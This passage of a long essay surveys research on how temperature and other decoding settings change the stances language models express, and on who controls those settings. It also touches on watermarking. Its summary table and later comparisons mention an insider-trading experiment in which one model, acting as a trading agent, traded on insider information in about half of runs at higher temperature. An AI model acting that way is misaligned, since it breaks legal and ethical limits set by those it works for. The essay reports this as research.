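Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, found that temperature had almost no effect on their measure of accuracy. They used real choices between pairs of policy proposals, 20 from each of 1,991 Chilean adults. They gave nine open-weight models each person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale, and had the models choose A or B as if they were that person. They ran all 39,820 choices at temperatures of 0, 0.2 and 0.7, with top-p at 1 and one answer per choice.

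On average, the nine models' answers matched the real person's choice 54.2 per cent of the time at T = 0 and 54.0 per cent at T = 0.7. The largest change for any one model was 1.2 percentage points.

This measure had little room to fall, however. Guessing at random between two options matches a person's choice half the time, so replacing every answer with a random guess would have lowered the average by only about 4 points. A model whose choices are almost unrelated to those of the person it imitates can change many of them without becoming noticeably less accurate.

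The mix of answers changed with temperature (T) in some models. On the last two choices for each person, which the researchers held back for testing, Qwen3-14B gave its more common letter about 60 per cent of the time at T = 0 and 81 per cent at T = 0.7. For the smallest Ministral model, the share fell from about 78 to 62 per cent. For the two larger Gemma 4 models, it changed by less than a percentage point.

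Qwen's shift is too large for ordinary random draws to explain. Suppose its more frequent letter is A. On the 40 per cent of choices where Qwen prefers B, sampling still gives B more than half the time, so A could rise only to about 80 per cent, even if all those choices were near-ties. The cause may be the way the software generated random numbers. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia used a fixed seed, the starting number for a sequence of random draws, for each run. If the software restarted from that seed at every question, every question received the same random draw, which would push many close decisions towards the same letter.

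Even at T = 0, swapping the positions of the two proposals changed between 17 and 31 per cent of the choices made by the three models in the study. Raising the temperature to 0.7 did little to restore the variety of a real population. On a map of preferences that the researchers built from the choices, the simulated people had 2.8 per cent of the human variance at T = 0 and 3.1 per cent at T = 0.7.

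Answers to repeated requests varied much less in a side experiment than in the insider-trading test. Qwen3-8B, running on a local machine at T = 0, returned a different letter the second time for 11 of 1,991 identical requests (0.55 per cent). It had to give only one letter, whereas the trading agent had to write a message.

### Answers built on ideological sources

Many products look up documents and place them in the prompt before the model answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues, 2026) examined whether temperature affects how much of the documents' ideology reaches the answer. The study's collection of about 1,100 scientific articles on Covid-19 included 116 that promoted treatments that regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine. Four models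 answered questions about the treatments and the research, at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9.

The researchers scored how similar the answers were to the source texts in meaning and vocabulary, with 1 meaning identical. Similarity was generally lowest at a temperature of 0.1, but the differences were small. Qwen2.5, the model with the highest similarity in meaning, peaked at 0.864 at a temperature of 0.5 and scored at least 0.85 at every temperature.

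The prompt had a much larger effect than temperature. Prompts that described the ideology of the sources and listed its typical vocabulary increased the resemblance. Depending on the measure, the effect size was 0.57 to 0.70 for the type of prompt and 0.16 to 0.24 for temperature, where 0 means no effect.

An answer's resemblance to an article also doesn't reliably indicate its stance. An answer that rejects hydroxychloroquine can share most of its vocabulary with an article that recommends the drug. Salari and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may be insufficient without human readers. The results show that low temperatures can make an answer borrow slightly less from its sources, but they don't show how often a model endorsed the treatments.

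### Why the results differ

The table sorts the experiments by the three kinds of change distinguished earlier.

| Study | Temperatures | Commonest stance | Share of each stance | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russo and colleagues, everyday dilemmas | 0 and 1 | Not reported by temperature | Indirectly: gap with people 3 to 12 points smaller at T = 1 | Not reported by temperature |
| Dickerson and colleagues, kidney patients | 0, 1 and 2 | Mostly unchanged, apart from a probable labelling error | Small changes for most models, from only 10 runs at T = 0 and T = 2 | Not measured |
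| Libert and colleagues, insider trading | 0 to 1 | Conduct, not opinion: one model went from rarely trading to trading in about half of runs | Up to 48 points in one model, none in three | Not measured |
| Debevc and colleagues, Political Compass | 0 to 2 | Cannot change with this method | Calculated: personas closer together at high temperatures | Not measured |
| Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, Chilean policies | 0, 0.2 and 0.7 | Not reported question by question | Match with people unchanged, mix of letters changed in some models | Not applicable: one letter |
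| Salari and colleagues, Covid-19 treatments | 0.1 to 0.9 | Not measured | Not measured | Resemblance to sources slightly lower at T = 0.1 |

Much of the remaining disagreement has an arithmetical explanation. How far temperature moves an answer depends on how divided the probabilities were and on which temperatures the researchers compared. For a choice between two single-token answers, the odds rule gives these shares for the less likely one:

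| Unmodified split | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 1.7% | 31% | 40% | 45% |
| 90/10 | 0% | 1.2% | 10% | 25% |
| 99.9/0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.1% |

Raising the temperature from T = 0.1 to T = 0.5 would have a 29-point effect on the first question and barely a 1-point effect on the second. Raising it from T = 1 to T = 2 would affect the second question more than the first. No change within the ordinary temperature range would have much effect on the third.

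Collapsed models belong in the bottom row, and the kidney results suggest that many were close to it. This fits the small change that Jang and colleagues found when they raised GPT-4o's temperature on poll questions. But newer models can still give divided answers. In another part of their study, Libert and colleagues had nine models, including GPT-5.4, act as an assistant at a financial company. The assistant had to decide whether to tell a customer directly how the company used personal data or just send a link, the option favored in its instructions. At T = 0.7, six of the nine models were closer to an even split than to a consistent choice. Each model's figure pools five wordings of the scenario, so some models may have answered consistently under each wording but differently across wordings. The researchers did not repeat this scenario at other temperatures.

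The number of options should matter too, because greedy decoding can discard more of the probability when there are more options. Three of the experiments offered two choices and the Political Compass offered four, but none varied the number of options for the same question, so the effect on real models has been calculated but not measured. Abels and colleagues did find that temperatures below 1 worsened predictions of national averages on survey questions with longer scales.

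Longer answers make the effect harder to predict. Qwen's violation rate rose faster than a single-token calculation would allow, and Debevc and colleagues found that letting a model write an answer before choosing an option changed its position on the compass. The type of model also matters. In the diffusion models that Che and colleagues tested, the sampler narrowed the range of opinions even at T = 1.

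The evidence that temperature can change how often a model expresses a stance is therefore fairly strong. The evidence that it commonly reverses the model's favoured stance is weak, because the kidney reversals are probably an error and the insider-trading result is about conduct rather than stance. In the experiments that also varied the prompt, changing the prompt usually had a larger effect than changing the temperature.

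### Top-p is mostly untested

None of these six experiments varied top-p. Libert and colleagues fixed it at 1, as did Fuentes-Jofre and Candia. Dhamala and colleagues did vary it, but measured how texts portrayed demographic groups. Jang and colleagues found that changing it made almost no difference to how closely GPT-4o matched the Pew polls, but GPT-4o already gave nearly all its probability to one answer on each question, so top-p had almost nothing to remove. Changing top-p could have a larger effect on a model whose answers are more divided, because it can remove a minority answer altogether, particularly when the software applies a low temperature first.

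## Which answer a model should give when views differ

Experiments can measure how a decoding setting changes the mix of answers, but they can't show which mix a model ought to produce. The case for calling a decoding setting a value choice rests on four claims:

1. The setting changes how often users see each stance.
2. No setting is neutral between stances.
3. Someone could have chosen a different setting.
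4. The difference matters to the people who read the answers.

If all four claims are true, whoever fixes the setting also decides how often the public sees each view, whether or not they meant to. It is hard to dispute that someone could have chosen differently, because temperature is a number and even a provider that locks it has picked a value. The other three claims need testing.

### Small effects and large audiences

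Settings do not always change the mix of answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, compared temperature 0 with providers' recommended temperatures and found no statistically significant difference for any of eleven models. Opposite shifts may have cancelled out in the pooled scores, but the result also fits the evidence on collapse, since any value choice in a collapsed model happened during training.

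When a model's probability is divided between stances, a change in temperature that has a small effect on each reader can have a large effect in total. Suppose a million people ask a question on which the model gives the majority stance 90% probability and the minority stance 10%. About 100,000 of them read the minority stance at T = 1, and about 12,000 at T = 0.5. Fewer than one reader in eleven gets a different answer, but the minority stance loses almost nine-tenths of its readers. An operator who sets one temperature for every question usually doesn't know which questions are divided in this way, so doesn't know how large the effect will be.

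### Is temperature 1 neutral?

T = 1 with no truncation is the obvious candidate for a neutral setting. Aboulalaâ points out that it is the only decoding rule whose output exactly follows the distribution the model learned, which makes it the right choice for studying the model itself.

But sampling faithfully from a model doesn't make its answers neutral between views, because its probabilities reflect which texts its developers collected and which answers their raters preferred. By the formula that Zhang and colleagues derived, preference training could turn a 60/40 split into 88/12. Sampling at T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unmodified, so it would reproduce 60/40 before that training and 88/12 after it, and at most one of those splits can be neutral.

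Giving each option an equal share of the answers makes each side's total depend on how someone lists the options, though it might seem fairer. With the options "for" and "against", each side gets half the answers, but splitting "against" into "against" and "strongly against" gives the opposing side two-thirds.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and that taking no action favours whichever side is already stronger. They add that a model could be neutral on average and still be biased in a particular answer, which is all that most users see. Borrowing from the philosopher Joseph Raz, they conclude that neutrality is a matter of degree. On that view, T = 1 has a real but limited merit, because it adds nothing to whatever tilt the model already has.

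### Choosing for quality

Engineers can reply that they picked the setting to improve the text and never thought about politics, and there is good evidence for this. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that providers usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, so that the models explore different lines of reasoning and don't get stuck in loops.

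A setting chosen for quality can still involve a judgment about which mistakes are worse. Philosophers of science discuss this problem as inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

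Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the argument from accepting hypotheses to choosing methods. One of its examples is the significance threshold in studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed cancers, and only a better test reduces both errors. Yet researchers usually take the threshold from their field's tradition or their statistics software, much as operators inherit a default temperature.

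Truncation poses the same kind of trade-off, between letting in nonsense and deleting minority opinions, but readers can notice only the nonsense. Engineers who tune the cut-off on text quality alone in effect give no weight to losing minority opinions. Eta-sampling, which keeps any token whose probability is above a low fixed floor, is an attempt at what Douglas calls a better test, since it is meant to separate rare words from wrong ones.

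Jeffrey (1956) raised the main objection to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He argued that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave decisions to the people who act on them. Whether a polio vaccine is safe enough depends on whether it is for children or for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify which. Rudner had already replied that stating a probability means accepting a hypothesis about that probability.

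Even if Jeffrey is right about scientists, his argument doesn't show that decoding is free of value judgments. A language model assigns probabilities and decoding acts on them, and Jeffrey's account places values in that second step. His vaccine example also shows why a general-purpose default is hard to justify. The same temperature may be used for a poem, a computer program and a question about abortion, although errors have different consequences in each.

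Quality is a value too. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that technical choices are value-laden because they promote characteristics that designers consider desirable, including purely intellectual ones. This does not show that engineers are biased. It also does not show that quality should give way to other values, since incoherent text serves no point of view. Quality may be a sufficient reason for a setting, but someone should first weigh it against the setting's drawbacks.

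### What one answer does to a reader

The remaining claim is that the difference matters to people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested this in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they repeatedly asked it an old moral question, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and some against, and they kept three of each. The wording of the question also varied, so random sampling may not be the only cause of the contradiction.

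They then recruited 1,851 US residents online. Each read a transcript with one of the six answers and judged one of two dilemmas. In the "switch" dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge. Some transcripts named ChatGPT as the source, and others attributed the same words to a moral adviser.

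The advice changed people's judgments in both dilemmas, and in the bridge dilemma it reversed the majority judgment. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference. Eighty per cent said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but the judgments they said they would have made still depended on which advice they had read.

As planned, the analysis covered only the 767 people who afterwards identified both the source and the direction of the advice. Less attentive readers were probably less affected, and excluding people after they had read the advice may have made the groups less comparable. Reading a supplied transcript also differs from asking one's own question. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) still found a similar influence in two further studies with 1,925 participants in total. ChatGPT's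 advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's did, though some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, were resistant.

So the value-choice argument holds where a model's probabilities are divided and readers take its answers seriously. It doesn't say which setting to choose.

### Four aims

Suppose a model supports compulsory voting in 60 per cent of its unmodified answers, opposes it in 30 per cent and is undecided in 10 per cent. In the population, 40 per cent support it, 50 per cent oppose it and 10 per cent are undecided. The table shows how many of 100 users would read each stance under each of four aims.

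| Aim | In favour | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable stance | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| The model's own proportions | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| The population's proportions | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| The range of reasonable views in each answer | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Always giving **the most probable stance** makes most sense when a question has a right answer. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and these are accurate estimates of which answer is right. The top answer would then be right 60 per cent of the time. Sampling would be right only 46 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), because it sometimes draws a less probable answer. Greedy decoding approximates this rule but can miss the most probable stance when that stance's probability is split across several wordings.

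Another argument for always choosing the higher-scoring option is that it can produce more total welfare. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied a mathematical model that chooses between two options using scores that are a weighted average of everyone's preferences. They proved that multiplying the scores by an ever larger number, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature towards 0, brings total welfare to its maximum. For example, if 60 people each gain one unit from option A and 40 each gain one unit from option B, always choosing A produces 60 units, while choosing A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent produces 52 on average.

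The result depends on what the scores mean. If the 40 people cared twice as much as the 60, B would produce 80 units and A 60, so the more popular option would be the worse choice. A language model's scores measure how likely text is to come next, not how many people hold a view or how much they care. The most probable stance on a contested question is therefore not necessarily correct or beneficial, and choosing it every time hides the 40 per cent of answers that differ. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive rules that limit the harm to any individual or group, so maximum total welfare is only one of the goals their framework allows.

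Sampling at T = 1 gives answers in **the model's own proportions**, which keeps those 40 per cent. The operator adds no editorial step, and a user who asks repeatedly can see that the answers vary. The main objection is that the proportions are not anybody's opinion and may reflect how often people wrote something down, how many copies of it the developers collected, or how typical it sounded to raters. Also, a user who asks once gets a confident answer that the model might contradict a minute later.

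Matching **a population's views** at least gives the proportions of a model's answers a clear meaning. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model distributionally pluralistic if, for a given question, it is as likely to give each response as the members of a specified population are. They consider this property crucial for simulating populations and testing surveys, but less suitable for settings such as customer support, where behaviour should be tightly controlled.

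They also state the main difficulties. Someone has to choose the population, and the right choice for a general assistant like ChatGPT is far from obvious. Common opinions appear more often even if they are harmful, although a designer could first exclude unreasonable ones. For many open-ended questions, nobody has counted how many people hold each view.

Temperature can't achieve this aim by itself because it never changes the ranking of single-token answers. In the example, the model favours compulsory voting and the population opposes it, and no temperature can make opposition the model's more likely answer. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the distribution from many prompts. Its method divides a country into groups by attributes such as age, religion and education, has a model write several viewpoints for each group, and then has a model answer the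 survey question from each viewpoint. The paper compares the averages with real answers from 131 countries, using a distance that is zero when two distributions match. For Qwen3-14B, the distance was 0.408 when the prompt named only the country and 0.276 with the paper's method.

That best result came from giving every group equal weight. Weighting the groups by their estimated share of the population did slightly worse, at 0.284, partly because the model made larger errors on the bigger groups. Wu and colleagues also estimated the answer probabilities at a temperature of 0.1 with top-p at 0.9. Under these decoding settings, a viewpoint on which the model was split 60/40 would count as unanimous, which removes some of the disagreement the method is meant to represent.

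If a model puts **the range of reasonable views in each answer**, nobody has to decide which users get which stance. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A model with Overton pluralism gives all such answers, as a set or combined in a single response.

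The best reason to present several views in one answer is that every reader can compare the arguments. Current assistants already do some of this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that longer conversational answers typically include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to include them deliberately, whereas an earlier method combined several models.

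The main objection to presenting every reasonable view is that someone has to decide which views are reasonable. If too many are included, the answer creates a false balance between strong and weak positions. Stating how much support each view has would help, but Sorensen and colleagues note that models struggle to do that. Presenting several views also can't work when the model must give a one-word reply or choose between two actions, and Fisher and colleagues warn that long lists of viewpoints can overload readers. A model could decline to answer instead, but Fisher and colleagues point out that refusing only one side's questions is also a form of bias, and that even a fact offered to avoid the question can look like an endorsement. If someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools, the reply "The current allocation is 30%" may seem to recommend 30%.

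The sampler matters less under this aim, because two answers that both cover the main positions can differ in wording without misleading anyone. It still has some effect on which view comes first and which ones the answer leaves out. Suppose an answer mentions a third position only if the model picks a token with a probability of 40 per cent over one with 60 per cent. Four answers in ten would mention it at T = 1, and none would under greedy decoding.

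### Votes and probabilities

Stances can be loosely compared to candidates, and their probabilities to votes. Greedy decoding then resembles plurality rule, under which the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority. Sampling at T = 1 resembles choosing the winner by drawing one ballot at random.

Gibbard (1977) analysed this lottery in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. The lottery is attractive because no voter can gain by lying. A ballot counts only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins, so voters do best to put their true favourite first. Suppose there are at least three options and a scheme never chooses one if every voter prefers the same alternative to it. Gibbard proved that such a scheme can rule out profitable lying only by picking one voter, by lottery or in advance, and letting that voter decide.

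Intermediate temperatures have a voting equivalent too. At T = 0.5, the sampler squares each probability and rescales, which is like drawing two ballots at random with replacement and redrawing both until they name the same candidate. At T = 1/3, three ballots have to match. These voting rules reward tactical voting. If three candidates have 45, 40 and 15 per cent support, a voter who prefers the third but also likes the second may do better by voting for the second, because an extra vote raises a squared share more when the share is already large.

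Gibbard called the lottery unattractive and considered all the schemes covered by his main theorem "grossly defective" for making community decisions. He had in mind a community that must choose exactly one option, where a single unlucky draw could impose a fringe candidate on everyone. His criticism has less force for a chatbot, because it answers millions of separate questions and no answer binds anyone. Over that many questions, the draws average out to something closer to proportional representation.

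A more serious problem with the analogy is that a model's probabilities don't correspond to voters. One prolific writer may have contributed more to the 60 per cent for compulsory voting than a thousand people who never posted anything. Protection against lying is also of little use if someone can add ballots, as a campaign could try to do by flooding the web with copies of its message. Finally, voters in Gibbard's schemes rank all the options, while a model's probabilities don't show whether the supporters of one stance would accept another as a compromise.

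The analogy works better in training, where there are real people to represent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats the people who compare responses as voters and the possible responses as candidates. Developers would choose a voting rule that gives each response a probability, then train the model to match those probabilities. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses the same framework to seek answers in proportion to the sizes of the groups in a population. If the training succeeds, T = 1 does have a special status, because sampling at that temperature follows the rule the developers chose. A deployer who lowers the temperature to 0.5 replaces that rule with a different one, perhaps without knowing that the developers had chosen one.

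### Consistency and uniformity

Krügel and colleagues call consistency an uncontroversial ethical requirement, since an adviser who gives different advice on the same issue isn't reliable. This is a serious objection to sampling. Two people in the same situation may get opposite advice, and a user who dislikes an answer can ask again until they get one they prefer.

Their finding about influence, however, also counts against giving everyone the same advice. Suppose an answer moves ten in every hundred readers towards its side. If half the answers take each side, the shifts roughly cancel across the public, although some readers have still changed their minds because of a random draw. Under greedy decoding, all the shifts would go in the same direction, which among a million readers means 100,000 people. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites a figure of about a billion ChatGPT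 messages a day and argues that any consistent moral tendency in the model could affect the morality of a whole society.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) begins its case for randomness with the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. On his account, if two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, giving each an equal chance is fairer than a rule that always favours one. Broome adds that if one claim is slightly weaker, it would be odd for that patient's chance to drop from half to nothing. He therefore proposes a lottery in which patients with stronger claims get better chances.

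The case for random selection is stronger when several employers choose from the same applicants. Suppose three employers can each interview 25 of the same 100 equally qualified people. If all three use the same ranking, 75 people get no interview anywhere. If each holds its own lottery, an average of about 42 people get no interview (100 × 0.75³). Jain and colleagues note that more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, use the same provider of hiring software, so it is a practical concern that many employers could reject the same people.

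Randomising sometimes passes over the strongest candidate. In their simulations, Jain and colleagues gave half the places to the top candidates and filled the rest by lottery from the next strongest. With normally distributed claims, this lowered the expected quality of the selection by about 2 per cent. With more than two decision-makers, it reduced the share of people whom everyone rejected by over 20 per cent. On Swiss data about who would remain unemployed for at least a year, the same lottery method made the selection only 0.8 per cent less accurate.

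They restrict the argument to scarce goods. Criminal verdicts, for example, should not be random, because each defendant has a right to a decision on the facts. They also accept the philosopher Brad Hooker's objection that it would be very unfair for a patient with a 1 per cent chance of survival to win a kidney in a lottery over a patient with a 99 per cent chance, so they allow a partial lottery that leaves out the strongest and weakest claims.

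The argument applies directly to a model that screens job applicants. Greedy decoding would reject a borderline applicant every time the model processed the same application, while sampling would give that applicant a chance, provided that the model's probability is some indication of the strength of the applicant's claim. Min-p at T = 1 behaves somewhat like the partial lottery, since it keeps both options in a 51/49 split and removes the less likely one in a 99/1 split.

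The argument applies less well to opinions. An applicant can have a claim to an interview, but it is unclear whether an opinion can have a claim to be heard. An opinion also isn't wrong just because it has only 1 per cent support. Answers aren't scarce in the way kidneys are, because one paragraph can include several views. Randomness is easiest to defend when the format allows only one view, as in a one-word reply.

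Variety could also come from having many different models. Fisher and colleagues call this neutrality through diversity. Each model may have its own leaning, as long as the models in use differ enough. Each model could then give consistent advice without the whole public hearing the same advice. The risk is that people will choose models that agree with them, and Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer such models.

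Krügel and colleagues prefer that chatbots decline to take a moral stance, ideally while giving arguments on both sides. That would remove much of the conflict between consistency and uniformity, because every user could get the same range of views. But every transcript in their experiment argued for only one side, so it is unclear how much a two-sided answer would influence readers.

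## Who chooses the settings

A deployer that chooses one of these aims may be unable to carry it out, or another company may have already chosen differently. A decoding setting can come from the laboratory that trained the model, the software that runs it, the company that hosts it, the deployer that builds it into a product, or the person using the product. One organisation can fill several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models, hosts them and runs a chat product on them. A hobbyist running an open-weight model at home controls everything except the weights.

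| Who | What they can set | What the next in line can see |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | The default, the permitted range, and any conversion of the requested value | Documentation and error messages |
| Serving software | Its own defaults, and the order of temperature and truncation | Documentation, and the code if it is open |
| Hosting company | Its own default, and whether to pass on, change or drop a requested value | Documentation, though the request may succeed either way |
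| Deployer | Any setting the host accepts, plus the system prompt | Usually nothing |
| User | The question, and sometimes the model or its reasoning mode | |

### How laboratories withdrew the controls

For years, developers could set temperature and top-p on most commercial models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have now removed that control from many of their newer ones.

| Model | Release | What happens to a custom temperature |
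|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | The API returns an error |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | The API accepts it, but not together with top-p |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | The API returns an error |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | The API returns an error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | July 2026 | The API ignores it |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | The API can return an error |

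OpenAI's restriction applies to models that reason before they answer. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a developer who tried to set GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 got the error "Only the default (1) value is supported." Another developer said earlier reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, had the same restriction. The chat version of GPT-5, which doesn't reason, accepts both temperature and top-p. In another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user who compiled a table of models up to GPT-5.2 noted that GPT-5.2 also accepts both settings when its reasoning effort is "none", the default, so a developer who turns reasoning on loses control of the temperature.

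For Gemini 3, Google Cloud strongly recommended leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the API ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k that a developer sends, and Google plans to return an error instead in future generations. Google's guide to the later Gemini 3.8 Flash still tells developers to remove all three.

Anthropic first restricted these settings in 2025, when it made developers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between temperature and top-p. With Opus 4.7, it began rejecting every non-default value of temperature, top-p and top-k, and it extended the rule to Opus 4.8 in May and Sonnet 5 in June (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). The notes for Haiku 5.5, dated 7 October, warn that code written for Haiku 4.5 can break for the same reason. In August, Anthropic also removed the three settings from its Python library,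 so a program that tries to set a temperature with the new version fails before it sends a request.

A developer who gets an error at least learns that the setting doesn't work. When the API ignores the value, as Google's does for now, the program keeps running. A deployer who set the temperature to 0 years ago and hasn't read the new documentation may still believe that every user gets the same answer.

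### Stated reasons and guesses

While developers could still change the temperature, Google Cloud said that it had optimised Gemini 3's reasoning for a temperature of 1.0 and that lower values could cause loops or worse performance, especially on complex mathematics. The evidence on repetition makes this familiar argument about text quality plausible, but it concerns the reasoning text. It does not explain why a deployer could not set a separate temperature for the final answer, although the reasoning may already have settled the answer's stance by then. Google's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash gives no further reason for making the default compulsory, and advises developers who want more determinism to write explicit rules into the system instruction.

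Anthropic's advice is similar. AI Beat (2026), a technology blog, says the company considered these settings a poor abstraction for controlling output. That may be the blog's own reading, since the passage it quotes from Anthropic's migration guide only tells developers to leave the settings out and use prompting instead. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. That is true of large hosted systems, but most developers who used 0 probably wanted less variation and would not have minded a rare difference between runs.

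Prompting is also a poor substitute for temperature in adjusting a model's stances. A deployer can prompt a model towards one side, or towards presenting both, but getting a particular mix of answers is harder, as Jang and colleagues found when they gave GPT-4o 70/30 prompts.

Developers using OpenAI's models had to guess at the reason. One forum user wrote that there was no justification to be found, and speculated that OpenAI might be adjusting the sampling automatically for different kinds of task. Another thought that temperature mattered less in a model that reasons its way to an answer, but neither offered evidence.

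Watermarking is a more interesting possible reason for fixing the settings, at least for Anthropic. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a hidden pattern in the choice of words, which the company introduced to comply with European law. A secret key and the few preceding words, rather than a random draw, determine which of several likely words comes next, and anyone with the key can later test whether a text fits the pattern. The method needs places where several words are likely, and a low temperature leaves fewer of them. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models, including Sonnet 4.6, whose text may not reliably carry the mark when a developer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. Fixed settings avoid that problem, but Anthropic hasn't given this as a reason, and it restricted the settings on Opus 4.7 four months before it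 published its explanation of the watermark.

The watermark is also a decoding decision that the laboratory makes for everyone. Anthropic reports that it has seen no effect on the content of Claude's answers, and compares the method to a board game in which players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The comparison seems fair for a long text, but it is less reassuring for a one-word answer to a fixed question. If the choice depends only on the key and the preceding words, and both are the same on every call, the model would give the same answer every time, even when its probabilities were split 60/40. A restarted random seed may have caused a similar problem in the Chilean policy experiment. Anthropic doesn't discuss repeated questions, and its method may well handle them, for instance because the model's reasoning varies from call to call.

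### What developers objected to

The longest complaint is *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a post by a paying customer on Google's developer forum. It lists uses that depend on the settings. Customer-service bots in finance or healthcare need consistent answers, and advertising copy needs variety. Researchers need to report exact settings so that others can repeat their work, and safety researchers need to test a model across a range of temperatures, which matters for auditing a model's stances. As a compromise, the post proposes giving anonymous users a limited range and verified, paying developers full control.

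Some of the post is unreliable. Its comparison table lists Claude Opus 4.8 as allowing full control of temperature, which Anthropic's release notes contradict, and the author later explained that the data came from Gemini. The claim that only Google removed the settings is therefore wrong. The point about testing is better supported. One developer replied that they start work on any new model by setting temperature and top-p to 0 and top-k to 1, to see what each change to the system instruction does. With sampling on, the developer would need many runs to separate the effect of an instruction from chance.

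Other objections were about notice. AI Beat points out that many programs had a hard-coded temperature of 0 and stopped working on Opus 4.7. A developer who posted *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* found more problems than Anthropic had suggested in its announcement. On OpenAI's forum, two developers reported moving back to GPT-4.1 because they couldn't get reliable behaviour from GPT-5 models, and a commenter on the Gemini post was moving to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that still accepts both temperature and top-p. None of these developers mentioned contested questions. They wanted control over consistency, cost and style. Any effect on the models' stances would have been a by-product, as it was for the engineers who designed the settings.

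### One setting for every product

Removing the controls may have made answers to contested questions more varied, because deployers who used to run a model at temperature 0 may now have to run it at 1.

Even at a temperature of 1, truncation can still change the distribution. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists defaults of temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 64. Google's customers can no longer change these values. With a 96/4 split between two option letters, a top-p of 0.95 removes the second letter, so about 40,000 in every million answers switch to the first.

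Deployers can still sharpen the answers by asking the model the same question several times and passing on the most common reply. With a 60/40 split, taking the majority of three replies raises the leading answer's share to about 65 per cent, and the majority of eleven to about 75 per cent. This costs three or eleven times as much, and a person or program has to sort the replies by stance. Deployers have no comparable way to flatten the distribution, because repeating a question doesn't make a rare answer more probable on any one call.

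The larger change is that deployers no longer decide. When each deployer picked a temperature, two products built on the same model could present different mixes of opinion. With a fixed setting, the laboratory's choice applies to every deployer, including those with good reasons to choose differently. A site that advises voters, for example, might reasonably want every visitor to get the same answer to the same question.

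### Open weights and their defaults

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it at any temperature. The developer can only suggest one, usually in the model's documentation or in a file named generation_config.json that comes with the weights. Serving programs handle this suggestion differently. vLLM's server uses the file's values as defaults unless the operator turns this off. Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, packages each model with its own settings file, which the user can edit. An operator of llama.cpp can set the values when starting the server, and a program can send different ones with each request. Someone who never changes a setting may therefore get different temperatures from different programs running identical weights.

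The model DeepSeek-V3-0324, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how far a requested value can be from the one that the model actually uses. DeepSeek's model card, which the hosting company inference.net reproduces as *DeepSeek V3 0324*, explains that the company runs its website and app at a temperature of 0.3. Many developers who use its API leave the temperature at the usual default of 1.0, which DeepSeek considered too high for this model. It therefore converts whatever they request:

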